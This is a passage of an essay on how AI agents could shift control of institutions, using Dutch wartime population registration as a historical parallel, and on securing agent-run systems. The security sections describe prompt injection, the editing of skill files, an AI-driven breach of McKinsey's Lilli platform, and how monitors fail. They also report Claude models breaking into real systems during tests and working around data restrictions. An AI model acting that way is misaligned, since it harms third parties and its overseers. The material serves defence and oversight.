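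The people entitled to direct this firm agreed to every step, so nobody has taken it over in the usual sense. Their agreement also makes the loss of control harder to resist than a coup, because employees never have to choose whether to obey a usurper and a court would have no culprit to punish.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume technology will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could be wrong if people react before they lose much, as the law firm's staff did. Voters could force larger reversals. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each loss of influence makes the next reversal harder, which is plausible but untested on the scale they describe.

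Rentier states are the closest real example of the mechanism, and they don't all behave alike. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, though it kept taxing its citizens. Institutions that people build while they have leverage may therefore survive the loss of some of it.

### What Amsterdam's records made possible

Scott's example of records serving a captor comes from the German occupation of the Netherlands. Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850, and from 1938 they had a separate card for each resident, which officials updated when the person moved or married. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. *Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2017) describes how Amsterdam compared the completed forms with its own records and marked the cards of Jewish residents with a "J" and a clip.

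According to Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register*, 160,820 people registered across the country. A wartime report reproduced by Lernen aus der Geschichte recommended the resulting central register to the administration, police and judiciary as "a tool and a central information point".

Also in January 1941, the German representative in Amsterdam, Hans Böhmcker, demanded an overview of where the city's Jews lived. Twenty municipal officials produced a first version within ten days, according to Design Museum Den Bosch's *Each dot = ten Jews*. The city later made a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. Anne Frank House's *The Amsterdam municipality maps out where the Jews live* calls this "unambiguous official collaboration".

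The occupiers needed advice as well as records. Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden*, recounts that they first planned to compile a list of Jews from the existing cards. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch head of the population registry inspectorate, told them this would fail because the cards showed who belonged to a Jewish congregation but not how many Jewish grandparents a person had. He said that tracing ancestry through older records would take years, and warned that the German security police lacked the expertise to keep such a list in order.

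The Germans switched to compulsory registration, and Lentz drafted the instructions. This account draws on Lentz's own recollections, kept in the file of a post-war inquiry into his conduct. If it is accurate, Lentz had the kind of knowledge that is supposed to let officials block a plan, and he used it to make the occupiers' plan work.

Other officials cooperated too. The inspectorate wrote to 324 of the 526 municipalities that had submitted forms, commenting on incomplete or incorrect ones, and the mayors soon supplied the corrections. Tammes found no municipality that sabotaged the registration.

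Historians disagree about how many deaths registration explains. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 27% of Jews in the Netherlands survived the occupation, compared with 60% in Belgium and 75% in France. The historian Hans Blom put most weight on the thoroughness of the Dutch bureaucracy, especially its nearly complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards. Other explanations include the strong position of the SS in the occupation government, help from the Dutch police, and a resistance movement that organized only after most of the deportations.

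Tammes compared 21 countries and regions to test the role of registration. Where registration came before deportation and murder, the share of Jews who died ranged from 18% in Bulgaria to 92% in the Greek region around Kavala. In three of the four places without registration, more than 90% died, but in the fourth, Denmark, more than 90% survived. Places with less registration tended to have higher death rates, although the trend was not statistically significant.

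In much of eastern Europe, the killers did not need lists because many Jews lived close together and local police or residents pointed them out. Undocumented knowledge did not protect the victims there, because people who had it were willing to share it.

Every Dutch municipality registered its Jewish residents under the same system, but Croes gives survival rates of 12% for Winschoten and 52% for Enschede. Officials in Zeeland began making lists in June 1940, before any order required it, yet the province had the highest survival rate in the country.

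These comparisons show that registration was not necessary for mass murder and cannot explain the differences between Dutch towns. They can't show how many people would have survived if the Netherlands had kept no registers, because every Dutch town kept them. The comparison between countries also combines different methods of killing. Lists may have mattered little where soldiers shot people near their homes, and more where police had to find individuals across a large city.

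Tammes himself thinks the high Dutch death rate seems partly due to registration. Officials kept addresses up to date, and most victims either received a summons by post or had police come to their homes. He thinks Amsterdam's map led to so many deaths because the city's police, under a collaborating chief, used the addresses to fetch thousands of people from their homes in the evenings.

The occupiers therefore needed both the records and people who would act on them. An AI agent can read the records and also do some of this work. It could stop the pensions or block the bank accounts of everyone on a list without needing a clerk to do it, though it could not take anyone from their home.

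### Law, authority and slow adoption

Knowing how an institution works doesn't give anyone the right to direct it. A rival with all of the medical supplies firm's skill files still can't sign for the firm's bank account or dismiss its board. If the rival tried, a court could reverse the transfers and guards could keep its people out of the building. These protections work well against anyone who starts without authority.

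It protects less well against a small group that already runs the institution, because its members can sign the documents and their orders look lawful. The occupiers of the Netherlands took advantage of this by having Lentz or the senior official at the Dutch interior ministry send the mayors their registration instructions, so following them looked like ordinary administration.

Outside checks also have to remain independent. Today an unusual payment may reach a bank employee who phones the firm about it. If the bank's agent approves any correctly formatted request from the firm's agent, the bank no longer provides much of an independent check, even though the two organizations are still formally separate. Kulveit and colleagues expect courts, administrations and security forces to adopt AI for the same reasons that companies do.

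Slow adoption may leave time to prevent a takeover. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of AI methods from product development, early adoption, and the longer adaptation of people and organizations. The 2025 essay of the same name, written with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. According to an Aalborg University course page, they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and consider existing institutions sufficient to keep people in control.

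The evidence on adoption partly supports them, since few organizations use agents for processes that cross departments. But average adoption is a poor guide to the institutions that matter most. AI developers such as Anthropic are among the fastest to adapt, and a small group that captured one would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to catch up.

*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI may differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. The forecast of slow adoption also does little to answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is itself slow. Institutions could use the extra decades to build checks on their agents or to hand them one task after another. The forecast is reassuring about sudden seizures of power, but it doesn't settle who will be in control after a long transition.

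### Who controls an institution that writes nothing down?

Keeping procedures undocumented can also make an institution easier to take over. For example, an office manager can end up running a small charity in practice because nobody else can do the job. If the charity wrote down how its payments work and gave two other people access, its board could replace the manager or at least notice what the manager was doing.

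Agents could help the board with this. According to the Belfer Center essay, modern technology "lets us all see like a state". An auditor or a trade union could use an agent to search records that once only an experienced administrator could follow. But being able to read the rules doesn't mean being able to change them. If one person sets the agents' instructions and permissions, the charity depends on that person as it did on the office manager.

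This is the best of the replies because it shows that codification can protect an institution as well as expose it. The argument is weaker for large institutions. An insider who relies on private knowledge can dominate one charity or department, but not a large ministry, where many such insiders limit one another. Someone who controls the agents, however, could change how every office works on the same day.

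The weakest premise in the capture argument is that staff will use what they know to stop a usurper. Lentz and the Dutch mayors knew enough to obstruct one, but they cooperated. To resist, staff also need to recognize what is happening, accept the risk and trust others to join them.

Even a refusal may achieve little on its own. In Athens, the Italians destroyed the lists of Jewish residents when they withdrew, and Rabbi Elia Barzilai and other community leaders refused to give the Germans a new list. The Germans instead ordered Jews to register at the synagogue, and deported Jews from the city in March 1944.

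In Denmark, the Jewish community had moved its papers to state archives before German soldiers raided its offices. News of the planned arrests leaked, a rabbi passed on the warning, and resistance groups took about 7,200 people to Sweden by boat. The missing lists helped, but so did the many people who warned, hid and transported others.

These cases suggest that an institution is protected less by secret knowledge than by having many people who can refuse to act. Writing down all of a firm's procedures weakens that protection only a little if several people must still approve and carry out an important order. Having agents carry out the order weakens it much more, even if some procedures remain unwritten.

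## How exposed are agent-operated systems to attack, and what protects them?

An outsider may be able to steal from the medical supplies firm without taking control of it, just by sending a convincing email to the right employee. Criminals sent such emails long before firms had agents, but an agent gives them another target, which may have access to the order system, the customer database and the refund account at once.

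### How outsiders can misuse an agent's access

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker writes to the agent. In the indirect form, the text is in an email, web page or document that the agent opens while working for someone else. The firm's refund agent has to read what customers write, so anyone who can contact the firm can put text in front of the agent. A language model receives its instructions and its working material in the same context and has no fully reliable way to keep them apart. Developers train models to ignore commands from outsiders, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't stop all of them.

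Attackers can also keep trying. If each malicious message has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A clerk who got 100 strange emails in one afternoon would tell somebody, but an agent that handles each case in a fresh session has no record of the other messages.

The damage an attacker can do depends on the agent's permissions. An attacker with no right to issue refunds can act through an agent that has it, and the accounting system receives a valid request from an authorized program. Firms may be tempted to grant an agent more access than it needs, because they can't easily predict what a task will require. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this problem among its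 open questions. Another is how to control what an agent reveals when it combines data. For example, an employee may have permission to see each department's headcount and total pay but not individual salaries. If the headcount shows that a department has only one member, its total pay is that person's salary.

Attackers may also be able to change the agent's instructions. For example, anyone who can edit a skill file can raise the refund limit it states from $500 to $5,000. A clerk who noticed the new figure in a handbook might ask about it, but agents are less likely to, judging by the experiment in which they followed a bad coding standard every time. An altered skill file also affects every agent that loads it, while an injected email usually affects only the session in which an agent reads it.

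### What an attacker could reach at McKinsey

Staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use an internal AI platform, Lilli, to search the firm's research and analyze documents. In February 2026 CodeWall, a company that sells automated security tests, attacked the platform with its own AI agent. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started without a login and within two hours could read and change the entire production database. CodeWall says this exposed 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts.

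The same database held the instructions that determined how Lilli answered questions and what it refused to do. CodeWall doesn't report changing them. But it points out that an attacker could have done so without releasing new software, and that consultants would have trusted the resulting advice because it came from their own firm's tool.

CodeWall says that it notified McKinsey on 1 March and that McKinsey closed the unprotected access points the next day. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. On 11 March, McKinsey (2026) said it had fixed the problem within hours of confirming it. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no sign that CodeWall or anyone else without permission had seen clients' data or confidential information.

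The two accounts are compatible if CodeWall could have read the clients' information but didn't. CodeWall says it looked at no more than it needed to confirm each flaw. But it also describes the stored chats as discussions of client work and says its agent retrieved some live data. Outsiders can't settle the question because, as D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, CodeWall did not publish enough detail for anyone to check its counts.

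D'Angelo, whose company also sells AI security tools, argues that the break-in itself had little to do with AI. CodeWall's agent exploited familiar software flaws and didn't have to trick Lilli's model, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not have prevented the attack. The AI platform increased the potential damage, because someone who could write to the database could also change the advice that consultants received.

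Agents can also take unauthorized actions without an attacker directing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected to the internet. Anthropic notified the affected organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around data access restrictions.

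### How the same changes can help defenders

Undocumented procedures are also hard to protect. When the hospital exception existed only in conversation, a caller who claimed to represent a hospital and mentioned Maria might have got a late refund. Nobody could have checked afterwards whether the refund was proper, because there was no rule to compare it with. Now that the exception is written down, a program can check every late refund for the hospital accounts manager's approval, while an auditor working by hand might check 20.

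Defenders can also use agents to look for weaknesses. CodeWall says McKinsey's own scanning tools had found no problems in Lilli, which had been in use for more than two years. McKinsey could have run a similar agent against the platform first, but it would have had to pay for the tests and for staff to fix any weaknesses the tests found.

#### Separate identities

If the refund agent uses Maria's login, the records will show that Maria approved whatever it did. An agent with its own identity leaves a clearer record, and the firm can cut off its access without locking Maria out. Booth and colleagues propose linking each agent's identity to the person it acts for, so that someone remains accountable.

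Buzz, the workspace that Block released in July 2026, gives every person and every agent a pair of cryptographic keys, according to Block's *Introducing Buzz* (2026). The holder signs entries with a private key, and others verify them with the matching public key. According to the documentation for Buzz, each message, workflow step and approval is a signed entry in a single log. If someone later alters an entry, the signature no longer matches. But a valid signature doesn't show that the agent made a good decision, because an agent tricked by a prompt injection into issuing a fraudulent refund will still sign it with its genuine key.

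The firm also has to issue these identities and cancel them when it no longer needs them. This can be a lot of work if agents start dozens of short-lived subagents, and a forgotten key may keep working for years. Booth and colleagues leave open whether an agent should have a permanent identity or one that lasts only as long as its task.

The July 2026 revision of MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, addressed a related problem. An agent may use several login services, and an attacker could try to make it mistake one service's reply for another's. McCaffrey writes that the application must now check which service sent a reply, and that this prevents a whole class of attacks. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, states more precisely that the application must check the sender's identifier if the reply contains one. The revision also bars reusing one service's login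 credentials with another. Tabata describes the changes as clarifications of established practice.

Tabata also explains how the revision supports long tasks. When an agent needs another permission, the application should request it while keeping those it has already requested. This avoids interruptions, but the agent's access can grow as the task goes on, so a firm that wants to keep access narrow has to decide when permissions expire.

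Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity company Okta are adopting the MCP extension for central access control, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* says administrators can also withdraw access centrally, which would help if an agent began to misbehave. But an attacker who gains control of the central login system can open many connections at once.

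Standards bodies have not yet worked out how all these parts should fit together. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the NIST draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, is still collecting comments and has yet to write a detailed project description, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The center plans to write a practical guide for companies eventually. The first phase will leave out agents from untrusted outside organizations, so it may not help the medical supplies firm deal with a customer's purchasing agent.

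#### Least privilege and approvals

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access it needs for its job. The refund agent needs to see orders and issue small refunds, but it doesn't need to read payroll or change a supplier's bank details. Its $500 limit should also be set in the accounting system, where editing a skill file can't change it.

A limit on each refund may not be enough. If an attacker got the agent to approve 100 false claims of $500 overnight, the firm would lose $50,000. A daily limit would cap the loss at, say, $3,000 until an employee looked into it. But it would also delay refunds to genuine customers when many of them claim on the same day, such as after a faulty batch of gloves.

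The firm can require a person's approval for actions with serious consequences. Kok Tin Gan, head of the security firm NyxLab, says the task is increasingly to govern what authority agents have and "which actions require approval" (Fortune, 2026). Good candidates are large payments, changes to bank details, and any change to an agent's own permissions or instructions.

Approval helps only if the person approving has information that doesn't come from the agent. Suppose an injected email convinces the agent that a stranger's claim comes from a hospital. If Maria sees only the agent's summary, she may be fooled too. The approval screen should take the customer's name, the order and the bank account directly from the firm's systems. Each approval takes Maria's time and makes the customer wait. If she gets too many harmless requests, she may start approving them without reading them.

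#### Versioned instructions

Firms can keep a history of every change to their skill files, as software teams do with code. The history shows who raised the refund limit and when, and lets the firm restore the earlier version. The firm can also require a second person to accept each change, and have agents load only accepted versions. Lilli's instructions lacked such protection if CodeWall is right that an attacker could have changed them without leaving a trace.

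These checks make it slower to correct mistakes. If fixing a wrong phone number takes two signatures and three days, employees may leave it wrong, and agents will keep using it. A firm could let the refunds desk correct contact details on its own and require a second signature only for changes to limits and permissions.

### Who reads the logs?

A complete log of what agents do is useful only if a person or an automated system examines it. Companies already struggle to review their agents' ordinary output, and the logs of how agents produced that output are even longer.

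Anthropic's security incidents show that logs are valuable but difficult to use. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three break-ins. The search missed some transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August, while collecting material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They contained evidence of a fourth break-in, which had gone unnoticed since January. Without the logs, Anthropic might never have learned of it.

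Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Reading them at one minute each would take about 4,000 people a year of work, so a first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

AI systems can read logs that people can't, but people still have to deal with what they flag. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a firm has 60,000 agent runs a week, about as many as Uber, and ten of them are harmful, the monitor would raise nine or ten correct alarms and about 600 false ones. At five minutes each, the false alarms would take 50 hours a week to clear. Employees who get used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss real ones too.

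A monitor can also act before harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For a business, each false alarm would interrupt legitimate work, so automatic blocking makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo.

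The monitor can fail too. If it runs on the same model as the agents, it may miss the same things they do, and text that misleads the agents may also mislead the monitor. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, recommends testing and securing the monitors themselves. The medical supplies firm could do this by planting a few made-up fraudulent claims each month and counting how many its monitor catches. Someone would have to invent new ones regularly and make sure that none led to a real payment.

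Logs are also valuable to attackers. The chat messages in Lilli's database were a detailed record of what consultants had asked. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a leak at another company, where an ordinary configuration error did more harm because the company logged every interaction. A firm can limit the damage by deleting old logs, but Anthropic could not have found the January break-in in August if it had deleted its transcripts after 90 days. One compromise is to keep a record of each action for years and delete the surrounding conversation sooner. Investigators would then know what an agent did but might not be able to find out why.

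### What to keep outside the agents' reach

The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance also advises organizations to be ready to shut down an agent and to check that they have contained the problem before restarting the agent. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but a firm that only uses agents may need to do the same. A firm will hesitate to shut down its refund agent on a suspicion if nobody can process refunds without it.

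For a manual fallback, employees at the medical supplies firm would need screens for entering refunds without the agents, and a copy of the refund rules that neither the agents nor someone who has broken into the agents' systems can change. The firm would have to keep both up to date even though it hardly ever used them. The screens would also give attackers a second way into the accounting system.

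The firm needs people who know how to use the fallback. If it handles 2,000 refunds a year and each takes a clerk 20 minutes, doing them all by hand would take about 667 hours, or a third of a full-time job. The firm could keep clerks in practice by giving them a random tenth of the cases. That would take 67 hours a year and cost about $2,000 at $30 an hour, and those customers would wait longer. The firm could then compare the clerks' decisions with the agent's, and Maria's eventual successor would see ordinary refunds as well as difficult ones.

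This is cheap because refunds are a small job at this firm. An insurer whose agents process a million claims a year could not keep enough staff to replace all the agents. It could still train a smaller group to handle urgent claims by hand during a shutdown and let the rest wait.

Dividing authority makes it harder for one attacker, or one deceived employee, to do serious harm. The person who edits the refund skill should not also be able to change the limits in the accounting system or delete the logs. The agent that prepares a large payment should not be able to release it, and a second agent running on the same model would be a weak check on the first.

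Dividing authority takes more people and more time. A charity with two employees can't spread these powers among four, but it can ask its bank to require a board member to confirm payments above a certain amount. The charity will then pay some bills late when the board member is on holiday.
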